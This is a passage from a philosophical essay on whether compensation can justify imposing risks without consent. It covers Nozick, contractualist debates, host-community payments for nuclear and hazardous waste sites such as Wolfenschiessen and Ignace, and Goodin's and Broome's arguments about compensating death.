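Some injuries may also be impossible to compensate, and some people who cause injuries have no money. Nozick therefore leans towards letting people act without consent and pay compensation afterwards only when the act does not cause this kind of fear and when asking beforehand would be impossible or very expensive, perhaps because nobody can tell who the victim will be. He concedes that he has not found a precise rule.

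Nozick thinks paying everyone exposed to a risk would be fairer than paying only those who are harmed, but enormously cumbersome to administer. He also shows how to turn either scheme into the other. People who receive small payments for exposure can pool them to compensate whoever gets hurt, and people whose estates will receive a large payment if they die can sell that claim while they are alive. At a 1-in-10,000 risk, a claim to $10 million is worth at most $1,000, the amount each of the chimney's neighbours originally wanted.

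Nozick needed some account of this kind because he hoped to show that a state could arise without violating anyone's rights, even though it would have to stop people from doing some risky things. He answered that those who become safer must compensate those they restrict. A society that forbids an epileptic to drive might owe him the cost of taxis, for example, though it would owe nothing to someone it stopped from playing Russian roulette on his neighbours. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that the attempt fails at every step. A central complaint is that Nozick tacitly relies on a restricted conception of natural rights, and a right does look restricted if others may cross the boundary it sets as long as they pay compensation.

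The legal scholar Barbara Fried (2012) argues in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* that whether to allow a risky activity and who should bear the losses it causes are separate questions. A government can allow an activity without compensating the people it harms, or forbid it and still compensate the victims of anyone who breaks the law. She calls Nozick's treatment of the two questions a "particularly spectacular train wreck". If she is right, sending money to people near an airport may settle who pays for the noise and danger without settling whether the planes should fly.

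Nozick's partial answer is that if the people who benefit from flying can afford to compensate everyone it hurts, this is evidence that flying is worth its costs. This is the Kaldor-Hicks test again, except that Nozick thinks the airlines, and ultimately their passengers, should actually pay. But the strength of this evidence depends on how accurately someone estimates what the neighbours would accept, and his scheme doesn't require anyone to ask them.

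### A price for pursuing one's own ends

The philosopher Peter Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, objects that compensation of this sort is "nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends". If someone may cross another person's boundary whenever he can afford the compensation, he has no need to consult that person, who can claim money but cannot refuse.

The problem with substituting compensation for consent is easier to see when the violation is repeated. Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, imagines a bully who regularly violates another person's rights and pays full compensation each time. The payments look more like a fee for continuing than an attempt to put things right. The fee may even fall over time, because a victim who comes to doubt her own worth may come to accept smaller sums as full compensation.

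Putting a price on harm does not always insult the people who bear it. A city that charges factories for their smoke may get cleaner air than one that makes each factory apply for permission, and few people would say that the factories disrespect them by paying. Railton's objection is strongest where the payer could easily have asked. If a company with one neighbour sends her a cheque without asking, it has decided for her that she would not have refused. An airline cannot ask ten million households one by one, but it can still consult them through public hearings or a vote, without giving each a veto. A company that believes its payments have settled the matter has little reason to do so.

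### From not minding to consenting

Defenders of paying without asking may say that the victim has nothing to object to, because full compensation leaves her indifferent. Hayenhjelm sets out the reasoning in steps, roughly as follows:

1. The victim is indifferent between being left alone and being harmed and compensated.
2. So she would not mind being harmed and compensated.
3. If she would not mind it, it is permissible.
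4. So anyone may harm her, provided they compensate her fully.

The third step has some everyday support. People who take their partner's umbrella can say the partner wouldn't mind, and they are usually right, because they know how the partner feels about lending things. A company has no such knowledge of the people downwind of its chimney, so it has to infer what they would say.

People can have good reason to refuse a risk even if a company offers enough money to leave them, by its estimate, as well off as before. Such estimates usually leave things out, and some people reasonably prefer what they already have to something equally good. A widow might turn down a house as comfortable as her own because she raised her children in the old one. Letting compensation replace consent also gives the least protection to the people who need it most. If leaving victims no worse off were enough, a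 company could do almost anything to a sufficiently poor family by paying for its food, housing and schooling.

Hayenhjelm thinks that even perfect knowledge of the victim's own preferences could not take the place of her consent. She describes a voter who has read one candidate's policies but not yet the other's, and prefers the first so far. Nobody else may cast her vote based on that preference, because she is entitled to decide when she knows enough to choose. Similarly, a resident who would probably accept $1,000 for a risk may still want to talk to a doctor first. The company also has to judge before it acts whether she will be indifferent between facing the risk with compensation and not facing it, when she has experienced only one of the two.

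These arguments do not rule out presumed consent in every case. A surgeon does nothing wrong by operating on an unconscious patient if almost anyone would want the operation, because the patient cannot answer and delay could kill him. A factory owner who skips asking because it is quicker cannot justify presuming consent in this way.

Hayenhjelm's other argument is that compensation can sometimes fully repair a wrong, but only if it expresses regret and an intention not to repeat the act. If a child breaks an antique gramophone and offers the owner her whole seashell collection, the shells don't cover the loss, but the owner could easily accept them as an apology. The Bullingdon Club, an Oxford dining society known for wrecking restaurants, reportedly paid generously for the damage, but the money expressed no regret, since its members kept doing it for years.

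A payment made before the harm resembles the club's money more than the seashells. The factory owner cannot sincerely regret a risk he is about to create and intends to keep creating. Hayenhjelm concludes that payment in advance may tempt people to agree to a risk, or even out the burdens of an activity everyone has accepted, but does not justify the risk by itself.

The argument about regret proves less than the argument about consent. People who pay in advance usually claim that the payment prevents a wrong, not that it repairs one. To reject that claim, we must already think that exposing people to a risk without their consent wrongs them even if they are fully compensated, and Hayenhjelm's conclusion depends on treating such exposure as a violation of rights. Her points about the voter and the umbrella support her conclusion better because they explain what the payment does not provide.

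In the essay collection *Compensatory Justice* (Chapman 1991), the philosophers Loren Lomasky and Gerald Gaus disagreed about a similar case, in which a backpacker breaks into a stranger's cabin to save his own life. Lomasky thinks the backpacker is justified but creates a moral imbalance that only compensation can correct. Gaus agrees that some infringements are justified and that money can make up for the harm they do, but he denies that it can ever right a wrong, because a wrong shows disrespect for the victim. On Lomasky's account, as on McCarthy's, the backpacker may break in because he would otherwise die. If he were in no danger, he would have no right to break in, even if he could easily pay for the damage.

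### People who gain on average from a rule

In 1980 the legal scholar Richard Posner argued that people can give a kind of consent to a loss even when nobody has asked for it. He started with someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses, who he said has consented to the loss if there was no fraud or duress. He applied the same reasoning to an entrepreneur who loses money to a competitor with a better product. The returns to running a business include a premium for that risk, so in his view the entrepreneur was compensated ex ante, before the loss occurred. Similarly, if a factory leaves a town and land prices fall, he held that the landowners were compensated when they bought, through a lower price that reflected the chance of the factory leaving.

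Posner then applied the idea to legal rules. Under a negligence rule, a person hit by a careful driver gets nothing from the driver, whereas under strict liability drivers must pay for all the injuries they cause. Suppose the negligence rule is cheaper to run, so a typical motorist spends $800 a year on insurance of all kinds instead of $900. A motorist who is eventually hit by a careful driver cannot sue, but has saved $100 in every year of driving. Posner concluded that motorists would have chosen the cheaper rule if asked, and treated this as implied consent.

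The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied the same year, in *Why Efficiency?*, that a rule's being in someone's interest is not the same as that person's agreeing to it. He had illustrated this in an earlier discussion of John Rawls. Suppose you would have sold me a painting for $100 on Monday because you didn't know what it was worth. On Tuesday you learn that it is valuable. I cannot go to court on Wednesday and demand it for $100 on the ground that you would have agreed on Monday. You didn't agree, and your willingness to sell on Monday is no longer a reason to hold you to that price.

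Posner's examples also differ in how much choice people had. The lottery player chose to buy a ticket, the motorist never chose the law of negligence, and the landowners fall somewhere in between. Those who bought after people knew the factory might leave paid less, so they have little reason to complain. But the discount was a loss to whoever owned the land when the danger first became known, and that owner was not compensated. Studies of house prices near a hazard can therefore show that today's residents bought at a discount even if the hazard ruined the people who sold to them.

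Another difficulty is that not everyone shares in the average saving. The negligence rule may save the typical motorist $100 a year, but it saves nothing for a pedestrian who has never owned a car and faces danger from the same cars. Posner's argument works best where everyone is about equally likely to gain and to lose. Even there, the argument supports calling the rule fair, which is clearer than saying that people consented to it.

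### What each person could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so small complaints do not add up. Under this view, we may not kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because his complaint is far greater than any one of theirs.

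Contractualism does not claim that anyone has actually agreed to anything, so Dworkin's objection to Posner does not apply to it directly. But contractualists disagree about how to treat risks. Endörfer's *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, 2025) examines this dispute using air travel. In the example, ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of serious injury from falling aircraft parts, so we should expect about ten injuries. One of the people hurt is Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses his left arm while working in his field.

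Ex ante contractualists consider each person's position before anyone gets hurt. People under the flight paths then don't have much to complain about, since a one-in-a-million chance of losing an arm is a small burden of a kind that people accept every day. Giving up air travel would be a greater burden for passengers, so planes may fly. The main attraction of the ex ante view is that it permits most of the ordinary activities whose prohibition would paralyze daily life.

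Ex post contractualists compare the complaints people will have once the expected injuries have happened. We do not know who will lose an arm, but someone almost certainly will, and that person's complaint is much greater than a passenger's complaint about a missed holiday. On this view, the planes must stay on the ground. Critics reject the view because it would also forbid driving and building houses, which predictably injure people too.

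Endörfer thinks that compensation changes the comparison. Suppose that $500,000 would fully compensate Jeb for his injury. The airlines could pay that sum to only the injured, or they could pay the same 50 cents to all ten million people, injured or not. Either way, the expected bill is $5 million. Ex ante, the two schemes are worth the same to a person who cares only about the average result, and that person would choose the second if it paid a dollar. The ex ante contractualist then has no ground for saying that anyone owes Jeb more than a dollar for his arm. Endörfer calls this result callous. The ex post view avoids it because it allows flights only if Jeb receives enough to answer his complaint.

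One reply is that people have a general duty to help the injured, whoever caused the injury. Endörfer asks how far this duty goes. If it covers only first aid and a ride to hospital, Jeb is still much worse off than he needs to be. If it gives him the equivalent of $500,000, the ex post view would allow air travel too, and the ex ante view would no longer be the less restrictive of the two. That would remove an argument for preferring the ex ante view, but it wouldn't harm Jeb. An ex ante contractualist could accept a generous duty of aid and stop claiming that their view is less restrictive.

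Another reply comes from Yunmeng Cai, who argues that guaranteeing compensation to victims would relieve the anxiety of everyone exposed to the risk. Endörfer answers that people cope well enough with one-in-a-million risks, and that the airlines could compensate them for any remaining worry by slightly increasing the advance payment.

Endörfer says much the same about risk aversion. Most people would rather have insurance against a disaster than its average value in cash, so they would refuse the 50 cents, but they would give up the insurance at some price. He gives $10,000 as an example and suggests that the cost would be light if many people shared it. But ten million payments of $10,000 come to $100 billion, or $1,000 for each of 100 million passengers, compared with five cents each for insuring the victims. Passengers could reasonably reject that. However, hardly anyone would demand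 $10,000 to give up cover against a one-in-a-million risk. A few dollars would probably be enough, and in that case his objection still holds.

The ex post view also has drawbacks. If no payment is enough to compensate for a harm, which may be true of death, the view would ban flights over people who gain nothing from them, unless the ban itself would cause deaths or comparable harm. Endörfer accepts this and suggests that perhaps planes should not fly over homes. He also holds that compensation does not excuse everything. A man who aims a loaded revolver at a stranger's legs and pulls the trigger acts wrongly even if he pays for the injury, because people can reject being treated that way regardless of the effect on their finances. This answers part of Railton's worry, but it leaves open which risks count as ordinary business and which as a kind of contempt.

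### Paying into a common pool

Jeb's problem arises because the same people receive the advance payment and bear the harm, and 50 cents is useless to a man who needs half a million dollars. Song (2019), in *Regarding a Risk-Pooling System of compensation*, proposes separating the payment for risk from the payment for harm. Anyone who imposes a risk pays its expected cost into a social pool, whether or not harm follows. Anyone harmed as a result draws the actual cost from the pool. In the example, the airlines would pay in $5 million and the ten injured people would receive $500,000 each.

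Nozick had already noticed that people could pool their own payments for exposure, but that relies on ten million people each deciding to put 50 cents aside, and Jeb might not have done so. Under Song's system, the money goes directly into the pool. The system also removes an element of luck for payers, because two equally careless drivers pay the same amount even if a child runs out in front of only one of them. A victim can recover in full from the pool even when the person responsible is bankrupt. Song argues that the system would reduce information costs and deter the right amount of risk, while leaving people free to take part in useful activities.

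Setting the charges would be hard for a new technology with no accident record, and a pool funded to cover average losses would run out of money if everyone were hurt at once. The pool also doesn't answer Railton's objection. The risk-taker pays the pool without ever dealing with the people in danger, so the payment is even more like a toll than Nozick's was. But the pool does make sure that victims get their money, which is a considerable improvement on a system that sends Jeb a dollar.

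### Benefits nobody asked for

In the cases so far, people receive money for bearing a burden. Sometimes the benefit comes from the risky activity itself, and the people who run it say that those at risk have already gained from it. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin discussed a case of this kind in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999). A rich man wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island, who are already comfortable. He cannot visit or communicate with them, so he drops a hundred cubes of gold, each worth $5 million, from a plane. He tries not to hit anyone. Most of the islanders are delighted, but one cube breaks a man's arm.

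The injured man keeps a cube and admits that, all things considered, he is better off. By Nozick's definition, he has received far more than full compensation. Yet he is not sure he would have agreed to the risk if the donor had asked. Shiffrin thinks he still has a legitimate complaint and that the donor owes him something for the injury.

She explains this by distinguishing between sparing people a greater harm and giving them something extra. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to save him from drowning, but nobody may break it to give him a better memory, even if he would be glad of it later. The islanders were not in trouble, so the donor did not have the rescuer's excuse.

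This principle could bring back the paralysis if it were applied to whole societies, because roads, airports and chemical plants all injure someone, and they give most people extra comfort as well as protection from harm. Shiffrin's verdict is also easier to accept because the donor in the example acts alone and on a whim. If the islanders' own council had voted for the drop, the man with the broken arm would still deserve treatment at public expense, but he could no longer say that a stranger had decided for him.

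Nozick himself denied that unrequested benefits create debts. In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system to broadcast music, stories and news, and assign each adult one day to run it. Even if you have sometimes enjoyed listening, he thinks you have no duty to give up your day, because nobody asked whether you wanted the arrangement. Nor can someone throw books into your house and then bill you for them. If enjoying the broadcasts does not oblige you to give up a day, it is hard to see how enjoying cheap flights or a useful chatbot could oblige you to accept a risk to your life.

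Many people think Nozick goes too far here. Someone who lives behind a sea wall seems to owe a share of its cost, even if nobody asked him before building it. But the wall protects him from drowning, and his share is presumably small compared with what he gains. Cases like this suggest that it can sometimes be fair to demand payment for benefits people didn't request, especially benefits they could not do without, but not that every benefit justifies such a demand.

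The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a condition that takes account of such cases. He begins with a right not to be exposed to risk and looks for reasons to override it. He thinks the best reason is mutual exchange. I may put you at some risk by driving, and in return you may do the same to me. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson generalises this, holding that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

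The condition is stricter than Posner's because it requires each exposed person to gain, not just people on average. It also requires the system to be equitable, and people can be fully compensated under a system that is not. The chimney's neighbours might each come out slightly ahead with a cheque for $1,001, while the factory keeps nearly all the profit and they bear all the danger. The gold drop does not clearly meet the condition either, since the islanders share no system of risk-taking with the donor, who runs no risk from them and has given them no say.

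Hansson allows that compensation can help make a system acceptable. Jeb gains nothing from passenger flights, so aviation alone does not work to his advantage. Payments to people under flight paths, or a guarantee of $500,000 for anyone hurt, could change that. But much depends on which activities count as part of the system. If it includes every risky activity in the country, Jeb probably gains from ambulances, hospital electricity and medicines that arrive by air, and he could hardly object to any single risk. If it includes only the planes above his field, almost any industry would have to pay its neighbours or close. A system can also benefit people without being equitable. A village that receives a clinic along with a toxic waste dump may gain on balance, but its residents still have grounds for complaint if the dumps always go to villages like theirs.

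## Paying communities to accept a hazard

A company that wants to bury nuclear waste near a town usually asks for permission first, unlike the airlines that fly over Jeb's field. But the town council or a majority vote decides for everyone who lives there, and much of the money goes to the town government rather than to residents.

Shrader-Frechette's *Risk and Rationality* cites a poll in which only 10 to 12 per cent of Americans said they would willingly live within a mile of a nuclear plant or hazardous waste facility. A region may therefore agree that it needs a waste site while every town in it refuses to host one. Host-community compensation is meant to break this deadlock by having those who benefit from the facility pay the town that takes it.

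### What towns receive, and when

The developer and the town do most of the negotiating. The companies that produce the waste, other towns in the region and the state siting authority should take part too, according to *Hazard Compensation and Incentive Systems*. Before construction, the town may receive cash or a benefit such as a fire station. Once the site is open, the developer may pay residents who have to sell their houses for less, and insurance may cover accidents. Of these, only the payment before construction is made entirely before any harm occurs.

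Minehart and Neeman (2002), in *Effective Siting of Waste Treatment Facilities*, cite a survey of Massachusetts towns in which safety inspections and groundwater protection reduced opposition more reliably than money, jobs or guaranteed house prices. The geographer Roger Kasperson would offer compensation only for risks that nobody can avoid. Economists would also let a town accept more danger for a larger payment, the kind of trade Hughes thinks employers should not offer workers.

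A town can refuse a hazardous waste site most easily before it signs anything. *Protest, Property Rights, and Hazardous Waste*, published in *Resources*, proposes that the developer offer a package of incentives and that the town vote on it in a state-supervised referendum. A right to withdraw is much less useful once the waste is buried, because someone would have to dig it up and find another town to take it.

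Offers to pay communities often fail. Between 1981 and 1990, developers tried six times to find a site for a hazardous waste facility in Massachusetts, under laws designed around incentives. All six attempts failed, and one company wrote off $16 million.

### Auctions for a waste site

Paying communities is difficult partly because a developer does not know the lowest payment each town would accept, and each town has a reason not to reveal it. *The Role of Compensation for Siting Noxious Facilities* (Kunreuther, Kleindorfer and Yaksick, 1985) gives the example of a town that would take a facility for $50,000. If the town knows that every other town will ask for at least $100,000, it can ask for $99,999 and still make the lowest offer.

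Their remedy is to make high bids costly. Each town submits a sealed bid stating the payment it would need, and the lowest bidder hosts the facility and receives its bid. With n towns, each of the others pays 1/(n − 1) of its own bid. Suppose four towns bid $3.75 million, $6 million, $7.5 million and $9 million. The lowest bidder gets the facility and $3.75 million. The others pay $2 million, $2.5 million and $3 million, a total of $7.5 million, which leaves a surplus of $3.75 million after the host is paid.

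The host might have bid $3.75 million because the dump would do it $3 million of harm, while having the dump elsewhere in the region would be worth $2 million to it. If it hosts, it receives its bid and comes out $750,000 ahead. If another town hosts, it gains $2 million and pays $1.25 million, a third of its bid, so it is again $750,000 ahead. A higher bid would leave it with less if another town hosted, and a lower bid would leave it with less if it hosted. A cautious town that knows nothing about the other bids therefore has a reason to choose this figure. The bid is still higher than the harm, so the scheme reduces exaggeration but does not eliminate it.

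To avoid the surplus, Minehart and Neeman set the payment at the second-lowest bid and charge all the towns for it in proportion to the waste they produce. If the four towns produce equal amounts and the second-lowest bid is $6 million, the three other towns pay $1.5 million each and the host receives $4.5 million. The host cannot get more by raising its bid, since it would either receive the same amount or lose the site. The second-lowest bidder could reduce its share by bidding less, but would risk getting the dump for too little money. If no town bids more than 15 per cent below its true cost, the true cost at the chosen site is at most 17.6 per cent above the lowest true cost.

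If the towns bid honestly, each also prefers this result to dealing with its own waste, so none has a reason to withdraw after seeing the bids. This assumes that harm grows more slowly than the amount of waste, and that a town that withdraws cannot use the new plant. That ban may be hard to enforce once the plant exists.

A facility's costs often spread to neighbouring towns, as *Hazardous Facility Siting When Cost Information is Private* points out, but these auctions treat each town as a single bidder that alone bears the costs of hosting. The payments that would get everyone to report their costs honestly also often conflict with common views about who should receive compensation. Shearmur and Shearmur (2015) raise a related objection to a bidding scheme by Herbert Inhaber, in which local authorities make the bids. A winning authority still has to decide which streets the lorries will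 use, so the same dispute can start again among its residents, some of whom may not accept the extra traffic at any price.

### When the offer of money lowers support

Offering people money can make them less willing to accept a hazard, contrary to the assumption behind all these schemes. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), by the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, reports a survey of 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a possible site for a nuclear waste repository. Asked whether they would accept the repository, 50.8 per cent said yes. The economists then asked the same people to suppose that parliament would pay every resident a yearly sum, and support fell to 24.6 per cent.

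Frey and Oberholzer-Gee first offered $2,175 to $6,525 a year. They then raised the offer to as much as $8,700 for those who refused, but almost nobody changed their mind. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), which summarises the paper, notes that the amount made no difference. A separate survey of 206 residents found a smaller drop in support, from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee think the payment crowded out a sense of civic duty. A villager may accept the repository because the country has to put its waste somewhere. Once the government offers $4,350 a year, the villager may start to consider whether the money is enough, and decide it is not. Minehart and Neeman summarise other research that fits this account. People are more willing to host a facility if they think it is needed, their site is safer than the alternatives and the selection process is fair.

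Some villagers may instead have suspected a bribe. Someone willing to accept the waste as a service to the country may still refuse it when money is offered, to avoid looking as if they had sold their vote. A survey can hardly distinguish this from crowding out, since both would lower support whatever the amount offered. The difference matters in practice because a council that negotiates openly for a public fund might calm suspicions of bribery without restoring anyone's sense of duty.

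The villagers could also have taken an offer of $4,350 a year each as a sign of danger. If so, larger offers should have alarmed them more, but this did not happen, and few respondents said they saw a link between the size of the payment and the risk. It is still possible that an offer of any size suggests danger.

The order of the questions may have made the drop larger. People who had just agreed without payment might have felt that taking money would make their first answer look insincere. A large German experiment on new power lines avoided this problem by asking each person only once. Payments to the community had no effect on acceptance, and payments to individuals reduced it.

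*Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) reports a survey of 1,001 Nevadans about the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain. Yearly payments did not significantly reduce opposition. People's willingness to accept the repository depended more on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and whether they trusted the Department of Energy, which also owned the weapons plants at Mound and Fernald.

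### Payment and agreement in Canada

Offering money does not always reduce support for a hazardous site. The Swiss village of Wolfenschiessen voted for a nuclear waste repository in 1994, after the developer had offered it yearly payments. In 2024, Canada chose a repository site with the agreement of both a township and an Indigenous nation.

The Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), a non-profit funded by the companies that produce the waste, ran the search. It took 14 years, according to Bruce Power's *NWMO selects Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation and Ignace area as the site* (2024), and 22 communities had expressed interest by 2012. The search narrowed to two areas of Ontario, one around Ignace township and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation in the northwest, and the other around South Bruce and Saugeen Ojibway Nation territory in the southwest.

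Ignace settled the terms before deciding whether to accept. In March 2024 its council voted unanimously to let the mayor sign a hosting agreement, but Township of Ignace's *Unanimous approval by Council on potential hosting agreement with NWMO* (2024) states that signing did not mean the township was willing. Ignace declared itself willing in July. News reports put the payments to Ignace at about $170 million over about 80 years, or roughly $1,800 a year for each of its approximately 1,200 residents. South Bruce would have received $418 million over 138 years.

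South Bruce's voters narrowly approved the project in October, and Wabigoon Lake agreed in November. CKNX News Today's *NWMO selects Ignace and Wabigoon Lake as hosts for repository* (2024) reports that Saugeen Ojibway Nation had still not decided when the NWMO chose the northwestern site on 28 November. Ignace was the cheaper of the two townships, but its area was also the only one where both the township and the First Nation had agreed.

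Ignace, in Canada, accepted both a payment and a repository, but this does not show that the payment persuaded it. Nobody asked the town to take the waste without payment, so there is no figure to compare with the 50.8 per cent of Swiss respondents who accepted a repository on those terms. Ignace had also volunteered in 2010 to learn about the project, and a town that volunteers is probably more open to a repository than one that a developer picks.

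NWMO's *Activities in the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation-Ignace area* describes the repository plan as moving forward, but the $26 billion project still has to get through a regulatory process. APTN News' *Northern Ontario site selected for nuclear waste underground repository* reports that this could take seven to ten years from the selection, so approval may not come until the early 2030s.

### What a majority vote settles

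Almost 49 per cent of the people who voted in South Bruce said no, and they would have had to live with the repository anyway if the NWMO had chosen their area. There is a good case for binding them to the result, because they had a vote and knew the terms, and requiring everyone's agreement would bring back the problem of paralysis.

Residents who are outvoted in a referendum on accepting a hazard have still not consented to it. Shrader-Frechette (1990), in *Perceived Risks Versus Actual Risks*, holds that imposing a risk is justifiable only if the people affected give free, informed consent and are compensated for the danger as they perceive it, even if experts think it is smaller. By the medical standard of consent, which she also applies to workers, a referendum does not justify imposing the risk on those who voted against it, just as a vote by most of a ward would not allow a surgeon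 to operate on an unwilling patient.

Her practical advice is less strict. She recommends negotiation through citizens' task forces and cites one in Tennessee that worked out safety measures and compensation for a proposed nuclear waste store. Local opinion then moved from negative to positive. Residents who still objected had not consented, but they had a chance to shape the terms. For them, as for the households under a flight path, a payment would have evened out the burden. Her rule about perceived danger would be harder to apply, since people who are paid more for being more afraid have a reason to exaggerate, as bidders do.

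The Tennessee store never opened, because the state opposed it and Congress cancelled the plan in 1987. The Wolfenschiessen project in Switzerland also failed, because voters in the surrounding canton rejected it in 1995 and again in 2002. Both results depended on how widely the boundary of the community was drawn. A narrow boundary leaves out neighbours who would share the danger but not the payment, while a wide one lets distant voters overrule the people who would live beside the site.

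Canada's plan has the same difficulty. Eagle Lake First Nation, which says the site is on its territory too, challenged the selection in court. Used fuel would also have to travel more than a thousand kilometres from reactors in southern Ontario, past many towns that had no vote. As a hazard spreads further, the host's agreement covers a smaller share of the people at risk, and no community could decline a hazard that reached the whole world.

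Future residents have no vote either. Someone who moves to Ignace in 2060 can take the repository into account, but a child born there cannot. The fuel will stay dangerous long after the 80 years of payments end. Today's residents may also find it hard to bargain well for their descendants. *Hazardous Waste Facility Siting* warns that many social and economic effects become apparent only during siting or over the long term, and that some are essentially irreversible and very hard to price.

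### Towns that can least afford to refuse

Been (1993) observes in *What's Fairness Got to Do with It* that developers without a compensation scheme tend to choose neighbourhoods that are unlikely to protest effectively, many of which are disproportionately poor. An auction gives every town a say, but it may send the waste to the same places, because a poor town has more to gain from the jobs and taxes and will tend to ask for less compensation. Shrader-Frechette's consent dilemma therefore applies to towns as well as workers, since those most likely to accept a hazard are often the least able to refuse it.

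Kunreuther and colleagues suggest adding a lottery to their auction to help poor towns. After a first round of bids, the authority draws one town at random and publishes its bid. The other towns may then bid again. The lowest final bidder hosts the dump, and the rest pay according to their first bids. A poor town can start very low, so that it would owe little, and then raise its bid to avoid the dump. But if it is drawn, it must keep its low bid and will probably host the dump for almost nothing.

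Minehart and Neeman would instead give poor towns' bids more weight. If the authority doubles them, a poor town's bid of $3 million counts as $6 million, and a richer town that bids $5 million gets the dump. This spreads dumps more evenly but may disappoint the poor town, which wanted the deal.

Defenders of host payments argue more generally, much as defenders of dangerous jobs do, that turning a poor town away leaves it just as poor. The objection is especially strong for Wabigoon Lake because Canadian governments made decisions about Indigenous land for generations without asking the people who lived there. An outsider who dismissed the nation's agreement as a product of need would be overruling the nation once more.

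This is a good reason not to forbid such deals, but it does not make every deal fair. Fairness depends largely on what a town loses by refusing. If it loses only the payment, it is much like the tree climber who has other work. But if it must also go without the clean water or the clinic that richer towns get from ordinary taxes, the developer is paying it with things it should already have had. A government that first provided those services, and paid for the town's own scientists and lawyers, would make it easier for the town to refuse. The town might then ask for more money, much as workers can when other jobs are plentiful, or reject the waste altogether.

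## Whether death and irreversible catastrophe can be compensated

Money could plausibly make up for heavy traffic or a fall in house prices near a waste site, but the site might also cause deaths. When a town bargains over such a site, both sides assume that enough money would make up for any of these losses. The political philosopher Robert Goodin (1991) argues in *Theories of compensation* that payments can make up for a loss in two different ways, and that only one of them can make an otherwise wrongful policy acceptable.

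### Replacing means and displacing ends

Means-replacing compensation gives people another way to pursue the goals they already had, such as an assistant who reads aloud to someone who has gone blind, or an artificial leg for someone who has lost one. Ends-displacing compensation gives people something different to enjoy, such as a Mediterranean cruise after a bereavement. A good enough cruise may leave a widow as well off as before by her own reckoning, but she still can't carry out the plans that included her husband.

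Many economists would see no reason to prefer one kind of compensation to the other, as long as the recipient is indifferent. Goodin replies that the payer has forced her to exchange one goal for another. A painter can freely sell a canvas that nobody could replace, but a government that takes the canvas and sends a cheque has made the exchange for him. Goodin compares this to someone who sells your house without asking and then points out that he got an excellent price. On his view, people should still receive ends-displacing compensation once they have suffered a loss, but it does nothing to legitimise a policy of deliberately causing such losses.

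He borrows an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser to show how people treat things they cannot replace. A woman might pay $5,000 for treatment that cuts her risk of breast cancer from 10 to 5 per cent, which implies that a healthy breast is worth $100,000 to her. If an insurer then offered her $100,000 of cover for another $5,000, she could reasonably refuse and insure only her medical bills, because the money would not give her the breast back.

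Neither kind of compensation is possible for the dead, who can't use new means to pursue their old goals or take up new ones. When a government pays £100,000 to the widow of a soldier killed by a sniper, the money may replace the wages she relied on, but the soldier gets nothing. Goodin thinks she should have the money, but he objects to an official using the same £100,000 beforehand to work out whether flak jackets are worth buying.

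### Broome's unknown victim

Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, used this fact about death to argue against cost-benefit analysis. He considered the method's most defensible form, in which the people who gain from a project actually pay those who lose. The cost of a loss is then the smallest sum that the loser would accept for it. If a project is about to kill someone who cannot leave money to anyone, no finite sum is enough. Any project that kills somebody would therefore seem to have an infinite cost and fail the cost-benefit test.

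The economist E. J. Mishan proposed pricing the risk of death instead of death itself, which is how economists arrive at a finite value of a statistical life. Suppose a tunnel will kill exactly one of 10,000 people, and each would accept $1,000 for the risk. Total compensation is $10 million, and the project may well go ahead. If people knew in advance who would die, that person would refuse any offer and the project would fail, even though the tunnel would kill one person in either case.

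Broome thinks that the low price merely takes advantage of people's ignorance. In one of his cases, a computer has put the victims' names in a sealed box, and the government approves the project because nobody has opened the box. In another, the government knows the names and keeps quiet. As a concrete example, he imagines a plan to close the only centre that treats a rare fatal disease while a laboratory is still working on the tests that will show who has it.

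Mishan's method can also rank a project that will kill a thousand unknown people above one that will kill a single known person. If people ignore a risk as small as one in ten million, the method could assign zero cost to a project that kills five people at random in a country of fifty million.

Officials don't know who will die in the tunnel, but they know that someone will, and that no sum would compensate that person. They therefore cannot excuse the low figure by saying they lack better information.

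Broome rejects the conclusion that the tunnel is therefore infinitely bad. A project that spares millions of people great suffering may be worth doing even though it kills someone. A compensation test can show that a project leaves nobody worse off, but it cannot settle whether a project that does leave somebody worse off is wrong.

He compares the problem to compensating people with roses. If no number of roses could make up for a rainy day, we would conclude that roses are a poor measure of large losses, not that fine weather is infinitely valuable. *Murdering Statistical Lives* (Linnerooth, 1982) finds the comparison incomplete. A rose is worth as much in the rain as in the sun, but money is worth less to people the less likely they are to live to spend it.

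### Agreeing in advance and leaving money to others

James Buchanan and Roger Faith replied to Broome in 1979 that the only test of whether a project makes everyone better off is whether everyone it affects agrees to it. Usher (1985) quotes their reply and sides with them in *The Value of Life for Decision Making in the Public Sector*. On this view, the tunnel passes if all 10,000 people accept their $1,000, even though the victim, like the buyer of a losing lottery ticket, would have refused with better information.

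Unanimous agreement is a good reason to build the tunnel if everyone knows as much as the government does. It also justifies leaving the box sealed, provided that people know about the box and choose to leave it shut. It does not justify the government's keeping the names secret, because people who agree to a 1-in-10,000 risk have not agreed to let someone hide the result from them. It also does little to justify agencies' applying workers' rates to people nobody has asked. Even where everyone does agree, this shows only that the victim consented to the gamble, which does not answer Broome's point that the victim ends up worse off.

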